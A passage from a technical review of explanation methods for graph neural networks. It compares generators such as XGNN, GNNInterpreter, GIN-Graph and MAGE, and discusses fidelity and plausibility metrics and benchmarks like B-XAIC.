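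A solver splits the possible graphs into groups. For each group, it temporarily allows fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the score of any real graph in the group. If that limit is no higher than the best score so far, the solver discards the whole group. Once no groups remain, it has proved that its best graph is optimal.

For a network trained on Is_Acyclic, the highest-scoring "cyclic" graph was always a complete graph, in which every node is joined to every other. The highest-scoring "acyclic" graph was a star. Complete graphs have as many cycles as possible, but with five or more nodes they resemble none of the graph types in the cyclic class.

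On MUTAG, the best "mutagenic" graph the solver found was a complete graph of carbon atoms. With eight atoms, every carbon has seven bonds, which is impossible. With five atoms, every carbon has four bonds, so the graph would pass XGNN's valency rule even though it looks nothing like the molecules in the dataset. MIPExplainer used no chemical rules in this experiment. Gaines and colleagues report that it could prove almost none of its MUTAG graphs optimal within two hours.

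They also ran XGNN on the same networks. The table gives the average lead of the target class over the other class, calculated from their published scores. If the lead is negative, the average scores favour the wrong class:

| Target class | Nodes | MIPExplainer: lead | XGNN: lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | 5 | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| Cyclic | 8 | 36.1 | 16.4 |
| Acyclic | 5 | 20.9 | −13.9 |
| Acyclic | 8 | 25.2 | −13.8 |
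| Mutagenic | 5 | 30.5 | −3.9 |
| Mutagenic | 8 | 93.1 | 7.3 |
| Non-mutagenic | 5 | 18.6 | −12.3 |
| Non-mutagenic | 8 | 15.6 | −28.4 |

In the retest, many of the graphs XGNN generated for the "acyclic" class contained cycles, the opposite of the original result. The set-up partly explains this. With the default settings, the generator sometimes stopped after one node, so Gaines and colleagues increased the reward for adding edges. Once a connected graph reaches its size limit, every further edge creates a cycle, so the larger reward pushed the generator towards cycles whatever the target class. Wang and Shen obtained high probabilities on MUTAG with the original settings, which also suggests that the retest understates what XGNN can do.

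XGNN's results also varied between runs. Over five runs with graphs of five to eight nodes, its "mutagenic" graphs differed from each other by 7.8 edits on average, a large difference for graphs of that size. MIPExplainer returned the same "mutagenic" graph every time, but it took between 11 minutes and nearly two hours, while XGNN took 9 to 15 seconds.

The complete graphs are harder to dismiss as search failures because, on Is_Acyclic, the solver proved that no connected graph of the same size has a bigger lead. If a generator returns a neat ring for such a network, the ring comes from the generator's rules or an incomplete search, not from the network's highest score.

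### What follows from a high score

A probability of 0.99 for a generated graph shows that this graph is enough for a high score, but not that the pattern inside it would have the same effect in a larger graph. The MUTAG classifier in the XGNN study averages its node embeddings. A nitro group makes up three of the five atoms (60%) in a five-atom graph, but only about 17% of an average MUTAG molecule, which has 18 atoms. The group may therefore have much less influence on the prediction for a real molecule.

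The generated graph may also contain a pattern that the network does not use to classify real inputs. Suppose a network's "mutagenic" score is the number of nitro groups plus five times the number of three-atom carbon rings. Gaines and colleagues note that carbon rings in MUTAG have only five or six atoms, so the second term is zero for every molecule in the dataset, and the training data would provide no signal to correct it. A generator would fill its graph with three-atom rings, even though every prediction on the dataset depended on nitro groups.

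In *GIN-Graph*, Yue, Qu and Gan (2025) looked separately at a network's reliance on motifs and at maximising its class score. The network recognised each of four motifs attached to random graphs with at least 99.1% accuracy. When the researchers deleted the motifs, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.2%, so the network depended on them. But the motifs alone had embeddings far from those of the complete graphs.

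Yue and colleagues also removed nodes at random in search of smaller graphs, and the motif always remained with some extra nodes around it. They infer that the motifs do not maximise the predicted probability. That inference is weaker, because a limited random search can easily miss the motif alone. The paper also says the procedure kept removals that *lower* the probability. Unless this is a slip, the procedure was not searching for a maximum.

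A maximising graph also doesn't show how many other patterns would score highly. If either a nitro or an amino group is enough for the model to predict "mutagenic", a generator can achieve a high score by always producing nitro groups. *XInsight* (2023) criticises XGNN because a single explanation with the highest reward can't cover the full range of the model's behaviour. Changing the starting atom gives some variety but doesn't guarantee that every pattern will appear.

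Wang and Shen show how a generated graph can nevertheless lead to a useful test. Their network recognised several motifs, including House-X, a house with both diagonals drawn in its square. The graph they generated for this class was not a House-X, but the network assigned it to the class with probability 1. From its structure, they guessed which features the network responds to and found eight other motifs with the same features. They then attached each of the nine motifs to the same 5,000 graphs. The network correctly labelled 99.8% of the graphs with the real House-X, but it also labelled 55% to 88% of the graphs with each other motif as House-X. Wang and Shen used the generated graph to form their hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from these 45,000 predictions.

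Classes defined by an absence are especially difficult because no drawing can display, for example, the lack of a cycle. The star that MIPExplainer returns for "acyclic" could equally suggest that the network looks for a hub, for nodes with one neighbour or for a small number of edges. Gaines and colleagues make the same point about harmless molecules, which lack mutagenic features and may have no features in common. Yue and colleagues found that a nearly complete graph and a path-like graph both scored almost 100% for "non-mutagenic". When such different graphs score equally well, the atoms and shapes in any one of them may be incidental, as the chlorine in XGNN's pictures could be.

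As a partial remedy, Gaines and colleagues generate two graphs at once. The graphs can differ by at most a few edges, and the solver looks for the pair with the largest difference in the target class's lead. For "star", with up to three changes allowed, the higher-scoring graph had edges between outer nodes removed, which shows that the absence of those edges matters. A single generated star could not have shown this. For "wheel", the changes added edges between outer nodes to form a rim.

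The pairs can still be hard to interpret. For "lollipop" (a complete graph with a tail), the changes mainly removed evidence for "star" and created no recognisable lollipop. Neither graph in a pair has to resemble the training data or belong to the target class. When Gaines and colleagues required the higher-scoring graph to belong to the target class, the graphs became harder to recognise as examples of their class.

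## Keeping generated graphs close to the training data

A search that can build any graph may return one that scores very high but looks nothing like the training data, as MIPExplainer did with its complete graph of eight carbon atoms. The network's output for such an out-of-distribution graph may reveal little about how the network treats real molecules.

Wang and Shen's GNNInterpreter generates graphs that maximise a class score, with an added term that keeps them similar to the training data. The graphs it generated for the "mutagenic" class of MUTAG contained nitro groups (NO₂), but without the term they had much higher raw scores and no nitro groups.

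XGNN uses hand-written rules, such as a limit on the number of bonds per atom, to keep generated graphs realistic. Later methods learn from the data what a realistic graph looks like, which also works outside chemistry. But the more closely a generated graph must follow the data, the less it can reveal about a network that behaves oddly.

### How GNNInterpreter works

GNNInterpreter learns a probability for every possible edge and node type, then draws graphs from these probabilities. It maximises

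$$\mathbb{E}_{G\sim P}\big[\phi_c(G)+\mu\,\cos\big(\psi(G),\bar\psi_c\big)\big]$$

Here φ_c(G) is the network's raw score for class c, and ψ(G) is the embedding it computes for the whole graph. The average embedding of the training graphs in class c is ψ̄_c. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and μ sets how much this similarity counts. The search has five steps:

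1. Fix the maximum number of nodes and give every pair of nodes an adjustable number ω. The sigmoid of ω is the probability θ of an edge between them. Similar numbers determine each node's type.
2. Draw ten "soft" graphs, in which edges and types can take fractional values.
3. Run these graphs through the network, average the objective and subtract some penalties.
4. Adjust all the numbers by gradient ascent and return to step 2 until they settle.
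5. Draw ordinary graphs, with whole edges, from the final probabilities.

Step 2 makes gradient ascent possible. For each pair of nodes, the method draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$\tilde a=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\omega+\log\varepsilon-\log(1-\varepsilon)}{\tau}\right)$$

Suppose ω is 0, so the edge has a probability of 0.5. With τ = 0.2, the value Wang and Shen used, drawing ε = 0.7 gives an edge value of 0.99, and drawing ε = 0.3 gives 0.01. The soft edges are therefore close to 0 or 1, but ã still changes smoothly with ω, so the gradient can pass through it.

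One of the penalties limits the graph's size. Without it, the method could keep raising the score by repeating the same pattern. For a budget of B edges, the penalty is

$$R_b=\mathrm{softplus}\Big(\sum\theta_{ij}-B\Big)^2$$

where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) is a smooth version of "x if positive, otherwise 0". With a budget of 10, an expected 12 edges costs 4.5 and an expected 8 edges costs only 0.02. Another penalty favours connected graphs, and the rest keep ω small, because the sigmoid is almost flat at extreme values.

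Step 5 draws each edge independently, so the final probabilities can't represent a choice between two patterns. If a graph should contain exactly one of two edges and each has a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the generated graphs will contain both and a quarter neither. Wang and Shen suggest rerunning the method from different random starting values to find several patterns. The penalties also need a lot of tuning. Wang and Shen searched for the best weights for each class, and the weight of the size penalty ranged from 1 to 10,000.

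### Comparison with XGNN on MUTAG

Wang and Shen generated 1,000 graphs per class with each method and measured the average probability of the target class. They also scored random graphs of about the same size as a MUTAG molecule:

| Source of graphs | Mutagenic | Non-mutagenic | Training time per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNInterpreter | 1.000 | 1.000 | 12 seconds |
| XGNN | 0.986 | 0.991 | 128 seconds |
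| Random graphs | 0.068 | 0.932 | – |

GNNInterpreter was about ten times faster, but the difference in probability is too small to matter. For the "non-mutagenic" class, even random graphs averaged 0.932, so a high score for that class is hardly evidence of a good explanation.

The graphs themselves differed more. GNNInterpreter's "mutagenic" example contained five nitro groups, while XGNN's contained one. Wang and Shen consider GNNInterpreter's example more accurate because mutagenic molecules in this dataset tend to have more nitro groups. The "non-mutagenic" example had no oxygen and no recognisable pattern.

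### Faults that the generated graphs exposed

The lack of a pattern suggested that the network labels a molecule non-mutagenic unless it finds enough evidence of mutagenicity. Wang and Shen call this "bias attribution". This default is a problem for explanations of single predictions, since no part of a "non-mutagenic" molecule needs to support its label.

To test the idea, they took 1,000 small random graphs and attached 15 atoms to each, arranged as five groups of three. They then varied how many of the five were nitro groups:

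| Nitro groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled mutagenic | 1.6% | 3.5% | 8.3% | 24.2% | 60.4% | 92.9% |

The network treats nitro groups as evidence of mutagenicity and predicts "non-mutagenic" by default. However, the test doesn't support Wang and Shen's stronger conclusion that the number of nitro groups is *the* feature behind a "mutagenic" prediction. An average MUTAG molecule has only 18 atoms, so few can fit four or five nitro groups and a carbon skeleton. Since the network classified 94.7% of the test molecules correctly, it probably also uses something that the random graphs lacked, such as carbon rings.

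The other fault they confirmed was that the network responds to misleading patterns. They tested look-alikes of Complete-4, a motif of four nodes all joined to each other, as they did for House-X. From the generated graph, they guessed that the network detects nodes with three neighbours of a different colour, and they found seven false motifs that fit this description. The network misidentified six of them as Complete-4 in 59% to 61% of graphs, but the seventh in only 2 graphs out of 5,000. Their guess was therefore close to the network's rule but not identical to it.

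The network made these mistakes despite a test accuracy of 99.6%. Its test set came from the same source as its training data and would rarely have contained the false motifs, so accuracy alone could not have revealed the problem.

### GIN-Graph adds a discriminator

A graph can match the average embedding of its class and still be unrealistic. The nearly complete graph and the path-like graph that Yue and colleagues found for "non-mutagenic" both had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the class average. One likely reason is that the embeddings come from the network being explained. If that network maps real and impossible molecules to similar embeddings, the similarity term can't favour the real ones.

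GIN-Graph therefore trains a separate network, the discriminator D, to distinguish real graphs from generated ones. A generator turns random numbers into a graph Ĝ and learns to minimise

$$-D(\hat G)-\lambda\log p_c(\hat G)$$

where p_c is the explained network's probability for the target class. D gives higher values to graphs that look real. With λ = 1, a graph with p_c = 0.99 and D = −3 has a loss of 3.01, while one with p_c = 0.70 and D = 1 has a loss of −0.64. The generator would learn to prefer the second graph, although the explained network is less sure of it.

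Yue and colleagues also propose a validation score for choosing among the generated graphs:

$$v=\sqrt[3]{s\,p\,d},\qquad d=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here s is the similarity to the class's average embedding, p is the class probability, and x is the number of edges divided by the number of nodes. In the real graphs, x has mean m and standard deviation σ, which are 1.12 and 0.044 for non-mutagenic molecules. A path of 18 atoms has 17 edges, so x is 0.94 and d is 0.0003. Even with s = 0.9 and p = 1, the path's validation score is 0.07.

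The score is a weak test of realism, though, because it ignores how the edges are arranged. Suppose one atom has bonds to all 17 others, and three more bonds connect pairs of those others. The graph then has 20 edges, so x is 1.11 and d is 0.98, although no atom can have 17 bonds.

The table gives the average validation score of each method's best 100 graphs. The house and Complete-4 classes come from the Motif dataset, and "green cycle" means a cycle of green edges:

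| Class | GIN-Graph | GNNInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 0.876 | 0.417 |
| Non-mutagenic | 0.751 | 0.675 |
| House | 0.748 | 0.012 |
| Complete-4 | 0.704 | 0.141 |
| Star | 0.986 | 0.323 |
| Green cycle | About 0 | About 0 |

GIN-Graph did better on almost every class and needed much less tuning. On the Motif dataset, it produced all four motifs correctly, but only after Yue and colleagues removed irrelevant nodes from the real graphs it learned from. Without this step, it produced a dense clump of nodes attached to a sparse random graph.

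GIN-Graph describes its result for the green cycle as acceptable, although the validation score was close to zero, so the score and the paper's assessment don't always agree. The graphs displayed were also chosen by eye, using knowledge of each dataset. This favours graphs with the expected pattern, whether or not the network relies on it.

### MAGE builds molecules from motifs

*MAGE*, published at a conference in 2025, introduces a method of the same name that assembles molecules from larger pieces instead of single atoms. It works as follows:

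1. Cut the molecules in the dataset into motifs, such as rings, by breaking the bonds that connect them.
2. For each molecule, learn a weight for every motif, so that the weighted sum of the motifs' embeddings leads the network to the same prediction as the whole molecule.
3. Multiply each weight by the molecule's predicted probability for a class. Average the results over all molecules that contain the motif, and keep the motifs with the highest averages.
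4. Train a variational autoencoder to reproduce the molecules that the network assigns to the class, using the chosen motifs and any remaining bonds as building blocks.
5. Generate new arrangements of the building blocks. If the blocks can join in several ways, choose the one with the highest class probability.

Suppose a motif occurs in two molecules, with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and the network gives the molecules "mutagenic" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The motif's average is (0.54 + 0.02)/2 = 0.28 for "mutagenic" and 0.12 for "non-mutagenic", so it counts mainly towards "mutagenic".

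Realism here means chemical validity, the share of generated graphs that are possible molecules. The table compares this with the average probability of the target class:

| Dataset | XGNN: valid | Probability | GNNInterpreter: valid | Probability | MAGE: valid | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 30% | 0.941 | 16% | 0.924 | 100% | 0.996 |
| AIDS | 81% | 0.962 | 8% | 0.729 | 100% | 0.989 |
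| NCI-H23 | Out of memory | – | 60% | 0.994 | 100% | 0.994 |

GNNInterpreter's results show that similar embeddings do not guarantee chemically valid molecules. On Mutagenicity, five out of six of its graphs were impossible molecules, yet the network gave them high probabilities. XGNN did better, probably because of its rule about the number of bonds. MAGE's perfect validity comes largely from joining pieces that are already valid, so it shows that the method works as intended but provides no information about the network.

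The probabilities are also less informative than they look. A generator trained only to reproduce real molecules, with no loss term for the class score, still produced graphs that averaged 0.983 and 0.989 for the two classes of Mutagenicity, compared with 0.998 and 0.994 for the full method. The network still influenced this simpler version by sorting the molecules into classes and helping to select the motifs, but imitating the molecules in a class is apparently enough for a very high score.

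### DiGNNExplainer generates first and asks the network later

Many graphs contain several types of node. The DBLP citation network, for example, connects authors, papers, conferences and terms, and the task is to predict an author's research area. The authors also have features that record which keywords they use. Das and Heindorf (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, developed DiGNNExplainer for such data:

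1. Take small samples of 10 to 15 connected nodes from the real network.
2. Train a diffusion model for each size, similar to D4Explainer's but able to handle node types.
3. Train separate diffusion models to produce the node features, including one for each class of author. A keyword is either present or absent, so the noise switches values instead of blurring them.
4. Generate 1,536 candidate graphs and discard those with connections that never occur in the data.
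5. Run the explained network on the rest and keep the graph with the highest probability for each class.

The explained network plays no part until step 5, so it can only choose from graphs that already resemble the data.

Das and Heindorf measured realism with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. These are the results on DBLP, where the spectrum summarises a graph's overall structure:

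| Method | Node types | Number of neighbours | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 0.708 | 0.802 | 0.054 |
| GNNInterpreter | 0.708 | 0.946 | 0.077 |
| D4Explainer | 0.708 | 0.493 | 0.111 |
| DiGNNExplainer | 0.023 | 0.096 | 0.556 |

DiGNNExplainer's graphs are reported to be the most realistic of the four explainers compared, although the ranking depends on the measure. They were closest to the real graphs in node types and numbers of neighbours, but on all seven datasets their spectra were the furthest from those of the real graphs.

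On DBLP with 50 features, the cosine similarity between generated and real features was 0.229, compared with 0.196 for a version that blurs the values. Two real authors may also have few keywords in common, so these low figures don't necessarily mean that the generated features are unrealistic.

On DBLP, the graphs DiGNNExplainer chose had an average class probability of 0.999, compared with 0.561 for GNNInterpreter, but the two methods explained different networks. Older explainers such as GNNInterpreter can't handle data like DBLP's, so Das and Heindorf gave them a simpler network that used only node types. When DiGNNExplainer explained a network of that kind, its average fell to 0.641.

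### PAGE takes its patterns from real graphs

*PAGE* presents a method that generates nothing. It looks for a pattern that several real graphs share:

1. Cluster the embeddings of all training graphs that the network assigns to the class. Take the three graphs nearest the centre of each cluster.
2. Score every set of three nodes, one from each graph, by how well their embeddings match.
3. Start from the best-matching set and repeatedly add the best match among the neighbours of the nodes already chosen.
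4. This produces one subgraph in each of the three graphs. Run all three through the network and keep the one with the highest class probability.
5. Repeat from other starting sets, and keep the best subgraph overall as the prototype.

The matching score multiplies the embeddings position by position and adds up the results:

$$s(v_1,v_2,v_3)=\sum_k v_{1k}\,v_{2k}\,v_{3k}$$

For the embeddings (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 1), the score is 2 + 2 = 4. It is highest when all three nodes have large values in the same positions.

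A prototype is always a piece of a real graph, so every connection in it occurs in the data. But the piece on its own may be out of distribution, as the isolated motifs were in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

The paper measures accuracy as the overlap between the prototype and the known motif. Correct elements count in its favour, and both missing and superfluous ones count against it:

| Dataset | PAGE | XGNN |
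|---|---|---|
| BA-house | 0.524 | 0.250 |
| BA-grid | 0.857 | 0.320 |
| Benzene | 0.667 | 0.250 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.909 | 0.688 |

PAGE found the complete benzene ring, while XGNN generated six carbon atoms but did not close the ring. On Mutagenicity, which the paper calls MUTAG, PAGE found carbon rings and nitro groups.

The paper measures faithfulness to the network by training networks on data with up to half the labels corrupted, then checking whether more accurate networks also give the explanations higher probabilities. The rank correlation on BA-house was 0.73 for PAGE and −0.40 for XGNN. On Mutagenicity, it was 0.44 for PAGE and 0.25 for XGNN. However, this measure rewards an explainer for finding the pattern in the data. A person who simply drew the true motif would probably score well too, because an accurate network is more likely to recognise it.

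### What realism can hide

Yue and colleagues distinguish explaining a model from explaining a dataset. The two explanations look alike if the network has learned the data perfectly. If it hasn't, a method that stays close to the data may show the pattern the network should have learned rather than the one it did learn.

GNNInterpreter's objective makes the trade-off easy to see. Suppose the network responds strongly to an odd pattern that never occurs in the data:

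| Candidate | Raw score | Similarity to the class average | Total with μ = 1 | Total with μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd pattern | 12 | 0.3 | 12.3 | 15 |
| Realistic graph | 8 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 17 |

The method returns the odd pattern and exposes the fault when μ = 1, but when μ = 10 it returns the realistic graph and the user sees nothing wrong. Wang and Shen used a weight of 10 for MUTAG, where the result contained the nitro groups that chemists would expect, and a weight of 1 for the Motif dataset, where the generated graphs led them to the false motifs.

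GIN-Graph's results on the Motif dataset are ambiguous for the same reason. It generated the correct House-X and Complete-4 motifs, which Yue and colleagues count as a success. But generating the correct motifs doesn't show whether the network being explained also accepted look-alikes, as Wang and Shen's did. Yue and colleagues explained a different network and did not test it on false motifs, so it may or may not have accepted them.

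On BA-Shapes, DiGNNExplainer's graphs contained 76.6% of the known motifs, the best result of any method tested, yet the network gave these graphs an average probability of only 0.315 for their target classes. Das and Heindorf explain that the network was heavily biased towards the class of nodes outside any motif and often predicted only one of the four classes correctly. The explanation graphs therefore contained house motifs that the network often failed to recognise.

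Das and Heindorf call the share of known motifs "ground-truth faithfulness" and value it because unrealistic graphs can't inflate it as easily as they inflate the class probability. But the ground truth comes from the dataset, so a method could get a perfect score without using the network. For DBLP, which has no known motifs, they use groups of closely connected nodes in the real data instead.

MAGE assembles graphs from building blocks taken from real molecules, but Lu and colleagues include it in their criticism that a high-scoring generated pattern need not be what the network relies on in real data. MAGE also can't produce a ring that is missing from its list of motifs, so it could overlook a network's strong response to a three-atom carbon ring.

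How realistic a generated graph should be depends on what the network will be used for. If the network will only classify molecules similar to its training data, its response to impossible molecules does little harm, and a realistic graph is more useful. A company that screens newly designed compounds has more reason to worry about unfamiliar patterns, and an attacker could search for them. In those cases, the high-scoring graph without nitro groups that Wang and Shen set aside as uninformative would be worth investigating.

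A user can also run GNNInterpreter with several values of μ. If the same pattern appears at every setting, the pull towards the data probably didn't produce it. If a pattern disappears as μ increases, it may reflect a fault in the network or just be an odd graph with no practical consequences. To help tell which, the user can attach the pattern to real graphs and check whether their predictions change, much as Wang and Shen did with the false motifs.

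## Testing whether an explanation describes the model

An explanation that highlights a nitro group looks right to a chemist whether or not the network used the group. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes plausibility, which is agreement with human expectation, from fidelity, which is agreement with the model. Tests of both properties can give misleading results. Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with a motif planted in the graph. To measure fidelity, they remove the highlighted part of the graph, or keep only that part, and run the network again.

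### When the network solves the task another way

The usual metric for the motif test is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen motif edge gets a higher importance score than a randomly chosen edge outside the motif. A perfect explanation has an AUROC of 1, and random importance scores give 0.5.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, challenged the assumption that an accurate network must have learned the motif. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises three of their objections. The first is that a network may recognise only one class and predict the other by default. In BA-2Motifs, it could detect only houses and predict "cycle" whenever it detects none. The cycle then plays no part in the prediction, but an explainer that highlights it scores perfectly against the ground truth, while one that correctly highlights nothing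 is marked wrong.

Longa and colleagues call such networks "lazy" and saw signs of this behavior on the Grid-House dataset, where graphs in one class contain either a grid or a house and graphs in the other contain both. More plausible explanations tended to have higher fidelity for the class with both motifs, but high plausibility went with low fidelity for the other class.

The second objection is that part of a motif may be enough to identify the class. In the Grid dataset of Longa and colleagues, the random base graphs contain no squares, so one square is sufficient. If the planted grid is three nodes by three, an explainer that highlights only that square finds 4 of the 12 "correct" edges, although it may have found everything the network uses. The third objection is that a trivial method, such as always highlighting a node's nearest neighbours, can score well on some datasets without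 using the network.

*DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) trains a GNN whose nodes can take only a few discrete states, then replaces its internal calculations with decision trees, so that people can read the network directly. On PROTEINS, where the task is to recognise enzymes, the last tree unexpectedly ignores how the nodes are connected. It counts two kinds of node and predicts "enzyme" if there are not too many, so any explanation of this network that highlights a connected structure would be misleading.

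An explainer can also find the motif when the network relies on something else. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) tested explainers on a network trained on deliberately biased data, where they should have exposed the bias. PGExplainer instead highlighted much the same motifs as it did for an unbiased network, so it would have looked successful on a test that checks only for the motif.

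Faber and colleagues still recommend artificial data, but with tasks designed to avoid these problems. In one of their datasets, Infection, the correct explanation is the shortest path to an infected node. If several paths are equally short, Longa and colleagues compare the explanation with each and keep the best score.

### Removing or keeping the explained part

Fidelity tests need no planted motif. Let S be the explanation of graph G, G∖S the rest of the graph, and p_y the probability that the network gives to the graph's class y. The two standard scores, averaged over N graphs, are

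$$Fid_+=\frac{1}{N}\sum_G\big[p_y(G)-p_y(G\setminus S)\big],\qquad Fid_-=\frac{1}{N}\sum_G\big[p_y(G)-p_y(S)\big]$$

A higher Fid₊ is better because removing a necessary part should lower the probability. A lower Fid₋ is better because a sufficient part should preserve the probability on its own. Suppose the model gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being "mutagenic". The probability falls to 0.30 without the highlighted group and is 0.75 for the group alone. Fid₊ is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and Fid₋ is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15.

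*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) combines the two scores by taking the harmonic mean of Fid₊ and 1 − Fid₋, which is 0.70 here. The necessity and sufficiency scores of Tan and colleagues are similar but record only whether the predicted class changes.

Neither formula accounts for the explanation's size. An explanation that highlights the entire graph has a perfect Fid₋ of 0 and usually a high Fid₊, so scores are comparable only between explanations of similar size.

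A more serious problem is that both tests run the network on fragments of graphs. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) points out that an NO₂ group has only two edges, whereas the molecules in MUTAG are much larger. Training makes the network accurate on typical molecules but does little to constrain its output for two isolated bonds. If the network gives the bare group a probability of 0.10, Fid₋ is 0.80 and a correct explanation looks bad. Removing a piece from the middle of a molecule can also lower the probability because the leftover fragments are unlike typical molecules, which makes a poor explanation look necessary.

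Longa and colleagues found a clear example in their Stars dataset, where the class depends on whether a random graph has one, two, or at least three stars attached. When they gave their trained networks only the stars, every network predicted "three or more", even for a single star. A keep-only test cannot show whether the networks also used the random graph or whether the bare stars were too unusual for the output to mean much.

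### A version that leaves most of the graph intact

Zheng and colleagues change only a few edges at a time. They remove a random share α₁ of the explanation's edges, written S_α₁, for the first score. For the second, they keep the whole explanation plus a random share α₂ of the other edges, written R_α₂:

$$Fid_{\alpha_1,+}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_y(G)-p_y(G\setminus S_{\alpha_1})\big],\qquad Fid_{\alpha_2,-}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_y(G)-p_y(S\cup R_{\alpha_2})\big]$$

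With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, these are the standard formulas. With α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the graph never changes, so both scores are always 0. Zheng and colleagues used α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9 and averaged over 50 random samples. With these values, for a graph of 40 edges with a 10-edge explanation, the first test removes about one explanation edge, and the second removes about three of the other 30 edges.

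To check the scores, they took the true motifs and damaged them by removing some edges and adding irrelevant ones. They then correlated each score with the edit distance from the true motif. The table shows the results for Fid₊ minus Fid₋, where −1 is ideal because the score should fall as the damage grows. GCN is the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling, and GIN is the graph isomorphism network:

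| Dataset | GCN: standard | GCN: robust | GIN: standard | GIN: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.105 | −0.990 | −0.286 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | −0.781 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.990 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.105 | −1.000 | −0.990 | −1.000 |

The robust version ranked the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases. For the GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions ranked them in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on that dataset. But the check uses the planted motif as the correct answer. If this GIN solves the task without using the grids, the fidelity scores could be accurate despite not matching the motif.

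The robust scores are also hard to interpret on their own. With α₁ = 0.1 and a two-edge explanation such as NO₂, 81% of random samples remove neither edge, so most of the values being averaged are zero. The scores are better for ranking explanations of the same graph than for judging whether a single explanation is good.

### Results depend on the network

Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight types of GNN and six artificial datasets. All twelve highlight parts of an input, so the study covers factual explanations only. In graph classification, GCNs were the easiest networks to explain, as measured by both plausibility and fidelity. GINs were the hardest on every dataset except Stars. SubgraphX, which searches for influential subgraphs using Shapley values, did best on average across the networks.

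The reason for the gap is unclear, since the GINs in the study were about as simple as the GCNs. Longa and colleagues suggest that researchers have mostly developed and tested explainers on GCNs, so the methods may suit that design. An explainer's published score may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs on another type of network.

The aggregated results also hide some failures, because the ranking includes only the best-scoring class for each combination of network and explainer. In House-Color, where the classes differ only in the colour of a house, no combination did well on both classes.

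### Simple chemical rules in real molecules

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) introduces B-XAIC, a benchmark of 50,000 real molecules. Each label is set by a rule, so the relevant atoms are known. The seven tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus, any halogen, an indole (two particular fused rings), patterns known to interfere with laboratory tests (PAINS), more than four rings, and a ring of more than six atoms. The paper compares 16 explainers, all factual.

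Their main results are for a GIN, the most accurate network. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, exceeded 92% on every task when weighted by class size. But on the large-ring task, only 5.7% of molecules are positive, and giving both classes equal weight lowers the score to 70%.

To check whether the network used the intended atoms, Proszewska and colleagues replaced those atoms with carbon and kept the old labels. The F1 score fell from 99.8% to 0% for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indoles, which is strong evidence that the network relied on the replaced atoms. For PAINS it fell less, from 94.0% to 39.6%, so the network probably used other evidence too. They did not run this test on the ring tasks.

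They then scored the explainers separately on molecules with and without the pattern. When it is present, the score is the AUROC for finding the relevant atoms. When it is absent, no atom should stand out, and the score is the share of molecules in which none does, according to a standard statistical rule for outliers. These are averages over the seven tasks:

| Explainer | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
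|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Saliency | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| FastDnX | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Guided Backpropagation, Saliency and Deconvolution calculate how sensitive the output is to each atom. The first two were good at finding the relevant atoms, but they also singled out atoms in about half or more of the molecules without the pattern. PGExplainer, which scores only bonds, did this in 98% of those molecules. Proszewska and colleagues conclude that widely used explainers struggle even with simple patterns. The two scores need to be read together, because an explainer that gives every atom the same value would score 1 on molecules without the pattern and 0.5 on those with it.

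The second score assumes that a network treats all atoms alike when the pattern is absent. But a network that detects phosphorus might also respond slightly to sulphur, and an explainer that accurately highlighted the sulphur would score lower for it.

The same study suggests that out-of-distribution graphs are not always a problem. The network recognised halogens, boron, phosphorus and indoles with at least 98% accuracy in randomly assembled molecules, many of them chemically impossible. Cut-up molecules may therefore be a fair test for this network, although bare stars were not a fair test for the networks of Longa and colleagues.

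### Comparing explanations with random ones

In *Measuring What Matters* (July 2026), Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues compared eight explainers without using planted motifs as the standard. They generated about two million explanations for ten tasks, including predictions about edges and of continuous values. All eight were again factual. The selection rules excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX and the counterfactual method CLEAR, partly because every explainer had to score both edges and features.

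Their main measure of agreement with the model is pertinence. It deletes edges in order of importance and compares the network's output with the output after deletions in a random order:

$$\text{pertinence}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[C_{\text{expl}}(k)<C_{\text{rand}}(k)\big]$$

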